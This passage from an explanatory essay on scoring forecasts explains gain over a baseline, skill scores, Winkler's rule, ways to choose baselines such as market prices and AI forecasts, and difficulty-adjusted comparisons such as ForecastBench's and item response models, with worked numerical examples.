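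In another example from Paleka and colleagues, the gain can reveal knowledge that a calibration check would penalize. A hundred cardinals elect one of themselves as pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred wins. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favorites won, rather than 10%, and none of the others did. But with 1% as the baseline, this forecaster gains 3.3 bits on the winner, loses about 0.5 on the other four favorites and gains 0.7 on the remaining 95, for a total of about 3.5 bits, while the first forecaster gains nothing. Their average Brier scores barely differ, at 0.0099 for the first forecaster and 0.0085 for the second.

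### A long shot and a near-certainty

Two examples, of kinds that appear together on the annual lists, show how the gain works. In one, a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event that outsiders put at 5%. In the other, the forecast is 98% and the outsiders' estimate is 95%.

| | 60% against a baseline of 5% | 98% against a baseline of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a hit | +3.58 bits | +0.045 bits |
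| Gain from a miss | −1.25 bits | −1.32 bits |
| Hit rate needed to break even | 26% | 97% |
| Average gain if the forecaster is right | +1.65 bits | +0.018 bits |
| Average gain if the baseline is right | −1.01 bits | −0.023 bits |

The bold forecaster gains 3.58 bits for each hit and loses 1.25 bits for each miss, and so breaks even with the outsiders at a hit rate of 1.25/(3.58 + 1.25), or 26%. At that rate, the forecaster's 60% would be poorly calibrated, but the outsiders' 5% would be about equally far from the truth by this score.

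The cautious forecaster, by contrast, gains almost nothing from a hit, because everybody expected it, and a single miss cancels 29 hits. Over ten such predictions, nine hits and a miss lose 0.9 bits, and even ten hits gain only 0.45 bits. A bold forecaster with four hits out of ten would gain 6.9 bits, despite having the lowest hit rate of the three.

The same arithmetic applies to skeptics. Someone who gives 1% to an event that outsiders put at 10% gains 0.14 bits if it does not happen and loses 3.32 if it does. A skeptic needs many correct predictions like this to build up a good score, because outsiders also thought each event was unlikely. The skeptic gains more by correctly doubting something that most people expect. Giving 40% to an event that outsiders put at 95% gains 3.58 bits if it does not happen, the same as the long shot in the table.

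A hit earns log2(p/b), so its value depends heavily on the baseline b when b is small. Each halving of the baseline adds one bit. At a baseline of 2.5% instead of 5%, the bold forecaster's hit would earn 4.58 bits, while a miss would lose 1.29 bits, almost the same as before. A grader who underestimates how widely people expected an event will give too much credit for predicting it.

### Other ways to allow for the baseline

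Meteorologists have long used skill scores for this purpose. The Brier skill score is

1 − (forecaster's average Brier score)/(reference's average Brier score),

where the reference is usually the base rate. A forecaster who matches the reference scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The division does not correct the imbalance between common and rare events. In the example of the 100 questions, the forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events would score 0.16, and the other would score 0.34.

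A more serious fault is that the ratio can reward dishonest forecasts, because the outcome affects the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening and the baseline is 5%. Dividing by the baseline's Brier score changes the forecaster's error little if the event happens (0.95² = 0.9025), but multiplies it by 400 if the event doesn't happen (0.05² = 0.0025). On a single question, the forecaster would therefore get the best expected skill score by saying 0.4%, despite believing 60%. On a list of ten such questions, the best forecast is about 54% if the events are independent and the ratio uses averages over the whole list.

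Gneiting and Raftery explain that Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of this kind of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They still call such scores "generally improper", and a list of ten predictions is short enough for the problem to matter. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the Brier skill score is proper if its denominator is a constant calculated from other data, but not if graders use the frequency of events in the sample they are grading. The gain over baseline avoids this problem because it subtracts the baseline's score instead of dividing by it.

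Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that the usual kind of score, which averages over separately scored forecasts, cannot be both proper and "equitable". An equitable score gives the same expected result to every forecaster who always states the same probability, whatever that probability is. But if an event happens 5% of the time, a strictly proper score must give a better expected result to someone who always says 5% than to someone who always says 50%, although neither can tell one occasion from another. Peirce's measure for Finley's yes-or-no forecasts gave zero to both "always a tornado" and "never a tornado", but probability forecasts have no such natural zero, so somebody has to choose the baseline.

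The decision theorist Robert Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, tried to build the baseline into a proper score. He objected that the usual rules are symmetric, in the sense that a well-calibrated forecaster expects the worst score at 50%, whatever the base rate. In his alternative, a forecaster expects the worst score at the baseline. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will get right, uses a version based on the Brier score. The score is

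((1 − b)² − (1 − p)²)/w if the event happens, and

(b² − p²)/w if it does not,

where w is (1 − b)² for forecasts above the baseline and b² for the rest. The numerator is the forecaster's improvement on the baseline's Brier score. The divisor depends on which side of the baseline the forecast falls, but not on the outcome, which is why the rule stays proper. Repeating the baseline scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

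Winkler tested his rule on the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. Lai and colleagues report that a city's Brier score correlated at 0.87 with how often it rained there, and its skill score at 0.76. Winkler's score correlated at 0.44, so it depended less on the local climate and presumably more on the forecasters. Lai and colleagues then compared six cities from 2005 to 2009 and again found that Winkler's score varied much less with the frequency of rain than the skill score did. However, Winkler's score was considerably less precise for cities where it rained on fewer than a tenth of days.

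This lack of precision points to the rule's main weakness. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) notes that Winkler's score has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, because the possible loss grows as the baseline approaches 0 or 1. In the two cases above, the rule rewards the near-certainty slightly more than the long shot, but gives it an enormous penalty if it fails.

| Rule | 60% against 5%: hit | 60% against 5%: miss | 98% against 95%: hit | 98% against 95%: miss |
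|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over baseline, in bits | +3.58 | −1.25 | +0.045 | −1.32 |
| Winkler's rule | +0.82 | −0.40 | +0.84 | −23.2 |
| Metaculus's baseline score | +26 | −32 | +97 | −464 |

Winkler's rule measures how much of the available improvement a forecaster achieved. If an event was already expected with 95% probability and the forecaster says 98%, a hit earns 0.84, because the forecast covers most of the remaining distance to certainty. The rule may suit a weather service, which has to issue a forecast every day and may have thousands of them to average, but it works poorly for a list of ten AI predictions, because the author could fill the list with near-certainties and have a good chance of getting them all right.

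The last row of the table is the baseline score that Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions, 100 × (log2(probability given to the outcome) + 1). This is 100 times the gain over a constant 50% baseline. The score is proper, simple to calculate, and doesn't require an estimate of what outsiders expected. But 50% is usually a poor estimate of what people expected. A forecaster who only repeats the base rate for events that happen 5% of the time would average +71 points per question. The 98% forecast earns almost four times as much for a hit as the 60% forecast, although the 60% forecast's hit was far more surprising. Metaculus also has a peer score, which compares forecasters with one another.

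Raw Brier and log scores also implicitly reward forecasters relative to a uniform baseline, as Forbes (2012) observes in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*. A grader who uses them on yes-or-no questions is therefore comparing forecasts with 50%, even without specifying a baseline.

### Numbers and ranges

Some predictions are about a quantity, such as a company's revenue or the size of the largest AI model. A grader can turn these into yes-or-no questions by setting a threshold, but this discards information. If the revenue threshold is $30 billion, a result of $29.9 billion counts the same as $5 billion.

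A forecaster who spreads probability over the possible values can be given a log score, based on the probability density at the value that occurred. The gain over baseline is then log2(f/g), where f is the forecaster's density at that value and g is the baseline's. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, partly because it ranks forecasts the same way after a smooth change of scale. People can therefore forecast either the size of an AI model or the logarithm of its size without affecting the ranking, which is convenient for quantities that can grow tenfold in a few years. Other strictly proper scores may rank forecasts differently after such a change.

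The continuous ranked probability score, unlike the log score, gives credit for putting high probability close to the right answer but not on it. For every possible threshold, the grader calculates the Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the result will be at or below that threshold, then adds up these scores. The total is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the distance between the forecast and the result. The grader can subtract the forecaster's total from the baseline's to find the improvement.

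Forecasters often give only a range, such as an 80% chance that revenue will be between $20 billion and $40 billion. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score for such forecasts. It is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside, and lower is better. For an 80% range with a 10% chance of missing on each side, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result missed. If revenue is $35 billion, the forecaster scores 20. If it is $45 billion, the score is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. A more cautious range of $15 billion to $50 billion would have scored 35 in both cases.

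Among forecasters whose ranges capture 80% of the results, the one with the narrowest ranges is not necessarily the best. Gneiting and Raftery tested this with 100,000 simulated forecasts from each of three methods for producing 95% ranges. All three captured almost exactly 95% of the results. The method with the narrowest ranges, which averaged 3.79 units wide, had a worse interval score than one based on the true probabilities, whose ranges averaged 4.00. The narrower method had a lower average width because it shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain, which is when a reader would most need a range.

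## Finding the baseline: what should have been expected at the time

Calculating the gain over baseline requires a probability for every prediction, which the annual lists rarely supply. Most older records have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for lessons in forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that in most cases he could not compare them with any baseline. He suggests two easy baselines, a poll of broadly educated people taken when the forecast is made and a straight-line continuation of the past trend. A grader can also assume no change, count similar events, look up a market price, or ask an AI system.

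### No change and the continued trend

Suppose the best AI system correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test, up from 400 a year ago. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that some system will correctly answer at least 700 within the next year.

The simplest baseline is that nothing will change, so a record of 600 today will still be 600 in a year. This baseline requires only the current figure and is often right, as it was about JAX's share of code repositories. Taken literally, though, it gives every change a 0% chance, so a forecaster who gave a change any chance would gain infinitely many bits if it happened. The grader has to replace the 0% with a small number, and there is no obvious one. A hit scores one bit more against a baseline of 5% than against one of 10%.

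The trend method requires a series of past values. The grader extends the trend, then uses the size of past errors to turn the projection into a probability. Here the record rose by 200 in a year, so the projection is 800. If past errors in similar projections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 150 questions, 700 is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the projection, and the chance of reaching it is about 75%.

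Many predictions on the annual lists, such as a Supreme Court ruling on AI, have no data series to extrapolate. Where there is a series, the grader still has to choose how to extend it. A quantity that has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 will reach 12 if the last increase repeats and 16 if it doubles again. An extrapolation can also exceed the maximum possible value. In the example, the straight line reaches all 1,000 questions in two years and 1,200 in three.

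### How often past technology forecasts came true

For a one-off event, the grader can count how often similar predictions came true. Several groups have done this for technology forecasts.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of about 300 forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. In a larger 2012 study for the US Department of Defense, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but verified only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting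 Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, an engineer who worked on both studies, then checked the outcomes of 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so one made in 1990 for the year 2000 needed the event to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 35% of all the forecasts and 37% of the 128 about technology succeeded. The rate was 48% for forecasts that extended numerical trends and 16% for those from expert opinion.

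The 16% is a poor guide to experts in general, because almost all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The events Mullins could date also happened an average of six years earlier than the experts had predicted. If the prediction had been that something would happen "by" a date, an early arrival would count as a hit.

The evidence does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than a random guess, which would supposedly succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that does not prove the method was better. Expert opinion scored below the random guess. The 21% figure also assumes that the predicted events all happen within a 59-year window, but Mullins could date the event for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the test. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find its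 model of a random guess convincing.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each innovation on a five-point scale, and about 45% were rated accurate. The figure was about 80% for computers and communication and below about 50% for all other fields.

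*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell how surprising the successes were. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is easier to establish. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If that means they gave each innovation a 90% chance, and 45 of them happened, their log score would be about 90 bits worse than that of someone who gave each a 50% chance.

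Other studies also found large differences between fields. The textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* summarizes a 1976 study by George Wise, in which the success rate ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45% across 18 fields. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. Forecasts about information technologies were again more accurate than those about physical ones.

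| Forecasts | Share judged successful |
|---|---|
| Wise, 18 fields of technology | 45% in the median field (18% to 78%) |
| Albright, Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 45% (about 80% for computers and communication) |
| Mullins, 128 long-term technology forecasts | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti, military technology in 2020 | Average accuracy of 0.76 |

These rates use different standards of success, and none of them measures one-year predictions about AI. Albright's 80% for computing looks like the closest match, but it covers predictions that Kahn and Wiener gave 33 years to come true.

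Using the success rate of past forecasts as the baseline is also a problem, because that rate includes the forecasters' skill in choosing what to predict. Finley's tornado warnings had a 28% success rate, while the base rate was 1.8%. A grader who used 28% as the baseline for his next warning would give him no credit for knowing where tornadoes were likely. A past success rate is a fair baseline for judging whether someone is better than earlier forecasters, but it is usually too high for judging whether they knew more than an outsider.

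### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that the grader treats as similar to the one being predicted. The State of AI Report's 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would enter the Billboard Hot 100 top ten fits at least two reference classes. The prediction also allowed for a Spotify list, which is ignored here.

No such song had ever done so, but that does not make the chance zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate it. If an event has happened k times in n tries, the rule puts its chance on the next try at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The Hot 100 began in 1958, so by 2023 there had been 65 years without an AI song in the top ten, which gives 1/67, or 1.5%. But the grader could instead start in 2020, when OpenAI released Jukebox, which generated songs with singing. That leaves three years without a top-ten AI song, which gives 1/5, or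 20%. If an AI song had then reached the top ten, a forecaster who said 40% would have scored 4.7 bits against the first baseline and 1.0 against the second.

The shorter period is the better class. No AI-generated song was competing for the charts in 1965, so that year doesn't help estimate the chance in 2024. However, three years are very little evidence, and much of the 20% comes from the 50% that the rule gives before any data. Narrowing the class makes it more relevant but less precise, and for new technology the relevant class often contains almost no cases.

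### Market prices and crowd forecasts

A market price from the day before the prediction appeared avoids many of these choices. It reflects what traders knew, including trends and base rates, and it is dated, so nobody can adjust it later. A price from after publication is less suitable, because traders may have read the prediction and moved the price towards it. Even if the date is right, treating a raw price as a calibrated probability is an assumption, as noted in Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from developers of forecasting systems.

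Market prices are least reliable as a baseline in thin markets, where few people trade. If the best offer to buy a "yes" contract is 3 cents and the best offer to sell is 9 cents, the baseline could be anywhere between 3% and 9%, and the choice changes the score for a correct prediction by up to 1.6 bits. The last recorded trade may be weeks old, and one enthusiast can move the price with a small sum.

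Prices can also be too high for long shots, even when traders know better. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year but "yes" costs 3 cents. A trader who buys "no" for 97 cents has an expected payoff of 99 cents a year later, a return of 2.1%. If a savings account pays 4% and the market pays no interest on stakes, the trader has no reason to correct the price. A grader who uses 3% as the baseline will give a bold forecaster 1.6 bits too little credit for a correct prediction. Forecasting platforms where people state probabilities without staking money avoid this problem, although their members may neglect to update old forecasts.

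A market question may also be worded differently from the prediction. If a market gives an event a 30% chance of happening within six months, and the prediction allows twelve, the grader has to convert the price. If the event, having not happened in the first six months, is just as likely to happen in the next six, the chance over twelve months is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. That assumption rarely holds exactly, and it can fail when a company has announced a release date. Differences in threshold or source of evidence are harder to adjust for. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that markets and platforms cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that disputes over resolution criteria spoil many of those.

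### How hard it is to beat a price

ForecastBench shows that a market price can be a hard baseline to beat. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The standard question set includes the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an entrant with nothing to add can submit that price as its forecast.

In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 resolved forecasts on these market questions. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

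Dominus describes the market in this comparison as the price that entrants saw, but the test uses the price on the due date, ten days later. The due-date price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price that entrants saw. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 scored better than the price that entrants saw, although Dominus did not test separately whether luck could explain their lead. The finding that almost nobody beats the market is therefore better supported for the due-date price than for the price that entrants saw.

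Two entries beat even the fresh price in tests that did not account for the other 525 entries. One was a system from Cassi AI, and the other was the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, against 0.100 for the market. Chance could produce about two such results among so many entries, but other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

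An entrant's forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that traders missed. To look for such information, Vaticinus Research measured how much adding the forecast to the price improved a statistical model's fit to the outcomes. Over 25 rounds, forecasts from leading AI models improved the fit by less than 0.002 bits per question on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.13 bits, but they took part in only one of those rounds.

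A forecaster who only matches an active market has therefore done better than most entrants on ForecastBench, despite showing no gain over the baseline. Matching a base rate would be much less impressive, so a grader should not treat gains over prices and gains over base rates as equivalent. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which usually left little to gain. The price on a thinly traded question about an AI company may be easier to beat.

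### Forecasts by AI systems

An AI system can estimate the probability of any prediction exactly as worded, which removes the mismatch with market questions. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

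The best AI systems are now accurate enough for this purpose. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. A new comparison on other questions gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

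An AI forecast may do little more than repeat a market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites ForecastBench's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared runs of ForecastBench's test models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the tools of the best systems, so the comparison understates what an AI system can do without a price. Still, when an AI forecast and a market price agree, a grader may have only one independent baseline.

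Systems also differ in method. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that 40% of the top 15 prizewinners in a survey of system builders had their systems calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. A grader could collect forecasts from several systems on the day the list appears and publish the median, along with each system's name and version. A system queried a year later may have access to the outcome. The LessWrong commentator's AI estimate for the State of AI Report's 2025 list avoids this problem because it dates from October 2025.

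### When the whole field moves faster than expected

Assuming no change is an especially weak baseline for AI capabilities. New models often break records on AI tests, so a forecaster can earn several bits for each correct prediction that next year's models will be better than this year's, which hardly anyone doubts. The baseline works better for mergers and laws, because the status of many of them doesn't change within a year.

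A crowd forecast is harder to beat, but it can still be consistently too low, and there is some evidence that crowds have underestimated AI progress. Suppose a crowd gives each of 100 possible AI advances a 30% chance, and 50 of them happen. An optimist who has no idea which 50 will happen, and says 50% every time, still gains 0.74 bits on each hit and loses 0.49 on each miss, for a total gain of 12.6 bits over the crowd.

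The optimist had one valuable insight, that progress would be faster than the crowd expected, but the score counts it 100 times. Treating the results as 100 independent successes would be just as wrong, because a general slowdown could have turned many of the hits into misses together.

A grader can separate general optimism from insight into particular questions by correcting the crowd's probabilities before using them as the baseline. Moving 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the same correction moves 10% to 21% and 80% to 90%. Against the corrected baseline, the optimist in the example gains nothing, but a forecaster who could tell which advances were more likely still gains. The grader has to estimate the correction from earlier years, because using the year under review would build that year's outcomes into the baseline. If the crowd has already learned from its mistakes, the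 correction will be too large.

### One prediction under three baselines

In the AI test example, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that some system would answer at least 700 questions. Suppose the grader softens the "no change" baseline to 10%, finds a market price of 50%, and gets 75% from the trend. These figures are invented, but baselines can easily differ this much.

| Baseline | Probability | Gain if a system reaches 700 | Gain if none does |
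|---|---|---|---|
| No change, softened | 10% | +2.58 bits | −1.17 bits |
| Market price | 50% | +0.26 bits | −0.32 bits |
| Continued trend | 75% | −0.32 bits | +0.68 bits |

If a system reaches 700, the same forecast scores much better than the no-change baseline, slightly better than the market, and worse than the trend, against which it was too timid. Averaging the three baselines would give 45% and a gain of 0.42 bits, but would hide that the score is positive or negative depending on which baseline is used.

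It is better to report the range, from −0.32 to +2.58 bits, and say which baseline produced each end. The main figure should use an active market or a good AI forecast from the day of the prediction, if either exists, because both can account for the trend and for reasons it might break. For a whole list, the grader should total the scores separately for each kind of baseline, using only the predictions for which it is available, and should set the rules before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, the grader can easily favor one forecaster by scoring their correct predictions against a no-change baseline and a rival's against the trend. If one forecaster scores higher than another against the no-change baseline but lower against the trend, much of the lead came from predicting that progress would continue.

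## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

If forecasters all answered the same questions at the same time, a grader can rank them by their average scores. If they chose their own questions, the average also depends on how easy those questions were, and differences in difficulty can affect scores much more than differences in skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of seven AI models, attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model answering it.

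### Why an average rewards easy questions

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q, and reports q, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). This is largest at q = 50% and falls towards zero on either side, so it exceeds p(1 − p) whenever q is between p and 1 − p. Answering such a question makes the forecaster's expected average worse, even with perfect knowledge of the probability.

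With p = 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An event with a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the forecaster should skip it. One with a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.09 and would improve the average. The forecaster should therefore answer only questions with probabilities below 20% or above 80%. A forecast between 40% and 60% worsens the average whether or not the event happens. For example, a forecast of 45% scores 0.2025 if the event does not happen and 0.3025 if it does, both worse than 0.16.

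The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities on the questions they choose to answer. But it gives them no reason to choose difficult questions, and neither does the average log score.

In the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world politics, participants chose which events to forecast and knew they were aiming for a low average Brier score. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, analyzed three years of its data, with over 4,300 forecasters and 300 events, and found that almost 66% of the possible forecasts were missing. They assume that people favored subjects they knew and events that looked predictable. Comparing people only on the questions they all answered would keep these choices from affecting the comparison, but fewer such questions remain as the number of forecasters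 grows.

### Subtracting the crowd's score

Another remedy is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people. Because these forecasts are recent, the comparison also partly accounts for timing.

Comparing forecasters' scores with the crowd's still gives them an incentive to skip questions if the grader averages the differences. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it will not happen. Saying 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this perfect forecast would make a good forecaster's average worse. If the grader adds up the differences instead, any expected improvement on the crowd's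 score helps.

Adding up the margins by which a forecaster beats the average score on each question can reward answering questions one knows nothing about. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two get Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, where lower is better, for an average of 0.40, while the copier gets 0.36. If it does not happen, their average is 0.20 and the copier gets 0.16. The copier beats the average score by 0.04 either way. One top-50 forecaster on Metaculus thought that someone who mindlessly copied the site's median could reach its top 100 within a few months under the points system of the time. A grader can prevent this by subtracting the score of the crowd's combined forecast instead of the average of individual scores, so that the copier gains nothing.

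Metaculus now ranks tournament entrants by peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score (using natural logarithms) and each other forecaster's on the same question. If three people say 80%, 50% and 20% and the event happens, their peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. The scores on each question add up to zero. Metaculus sums them over the tournament and counts skipped questions as zero, so a forecaster has no reason to avoid a difficult question on which they expect to beat the others. Many tournament questions also hide the crowd's forecast at first, to discourage copying.

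A peer score depends on how good the other forecasters are. The same forecast scores higher against novices than against experts, so equal peer scores on different questions indicate equal skill only if the other forecasters were equally good. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could even raise their own score by making bad forecasts on the same questions from fake accounts.

Some researchers also standardize the scores. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. The division stops questions with a wide spread of scores from dominating the ranking, but like the Brier skill score, it can reward dishonesty, because the outcome affects the divisor. If everyone else's forecasts are close to 5%, their Brier scores will be about 19 times as spread out if the event happens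 as if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would then get the best expected standardized score by forecasting less than 1%. Adding more questions does not fix this, because each question has its own divisor.

### Estimating difficulty and skill together

ForecastBench has to compare AI models released months or years apart. At first it required every model to answer every question. It filled any gaps with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on "dataset questions", which a computer generates from records such as stock prices (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). This made scores comparable within a round, but later models faced different questions.

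In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a score adjusted for difficulty. For dataset questions, it relies on a statistical model in which

score = forecaster's effect + question's difficulty + random error.

The forecaster's effect measures skill, and lower is better, as with Brier scores. The graders estimate all the effects and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. They then subtract each question's difficulty from the scores on it and add back the average difficulty, so the result resembles an ordinary Brier score.

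In the following invented example, Ana answered two easy questions, Chloe answered two hard ones, and Ben answered all four.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.15 | – | – | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Chloe | – | – | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.205 | 0.085 |

Ana has the best average score and Chloe the worst. But Ana scored 0.06 worse than Ben on each of the two questions they shared, and Chloe scored 0.10 better than Ben on each of the two they shared. The statistical model therefore puts Chloe 0.16 ahead of Ana, although they answered none of the same questions. Adding these differences to Ben's average of 0.185 gives the adjusted scores, which put Chloe first and Ana last.

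This method wrongly assumes that Chloe's lead over Ben would be the same on every question. Ben scored 0.04 on Question 1, so a lead of 0.10 would give Chloe a score of −0.06, but scores cannot be negative. Leads tend to be larger on hard questions, and subtracting the difficulty does not account for that.

On market questions, ForecastBench uses the market price's own Brier score as the difficulty, so the adjusted score measures how much a forecaster improves on the price. Dominus found a similar weakness in this adjustment. As the price's Brier score rose across questions, the average forecaster's rose only about two-thirds as much, so harder questions offered more room to beat the price. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions made hardly any difference, though.

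The adjustment still seems much better than nothing. Dominus cites a simulation of forecasters of known skill by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. The adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the adjusted scores to the Brier Index, the 0-to-100 scale that Murphy also used. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by forecasting 100%. With ten independent questions, the best forecast is already very close to the forecaster's true belief. ForecastBench converts only the final average, over hundreds of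 questions, so the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

Index values from different dates are not comparable, because the average difficulty changes as questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market price had not changed.

The adjustment also requires the two forecasters being compared to have questions in common, or at least to be connected by a chain of forecasters who do. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models that had answered some of the questions from each set. Each extra link in the chain adds error. The Forecasting Research Institute warned in July 2026 that the comparison with superforecasters "grows less reliable over time".

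### Item response models

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare pupils who took different tests, and many use item response models. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the log odds of a correct answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

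Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016), in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted this approach to forecasts. They took the probability that each person gave to what actually happened and converted it to a scale without upper or lower limits, which avoids impossible values like Chloe's −0.06. In their model,

converted forecast = question's easiness + λ × forecaster's ability + random error.

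The number λ differs between questions and measures how strongly ability affects the forecast. If experts and novices do equally well on a question, its λ is close to zero and the question provides little evidence about who is better. The model also lets a question's easiness change as the deadline approaches, so it can compare someone who forecast early with someone who waited.

Bo and colleagues objected that this model was not tied to a proper scoring rule, although participants in the Good Judgment Project knew that it would judge them by their Brier scores. Their version estimates a forecaster's ability from a weighted sum of Brier scores that gives more weight to questions that better separate good forecasters from bad ones. Ability estimates from the project's first three years predicted forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year better than their earlier average Brier scores did.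 This is good evidence for the method, since a measure of skill should predict later performance.

The choice of method can also affect research findings. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* applied an item response model to data from the same tournament and questioned an earlier conclusion that teamwork and training had improved forecasting ability.

Item response models usually assume that one general ability matters on every question, but someone who is good at predicting AI models' test results may be poor at predicting court rulings. They also assume that missing forecasts are missing at random, after accounting for the observed data. If people answer only when they have special knowledge, the model will overestimate how well they would do on other questions. Merkle and colleagues thought it unlikely that forecasts were missing at random in their full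 data set of 1,593 participants, so they used only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions.

### Annual lists share almost no questions

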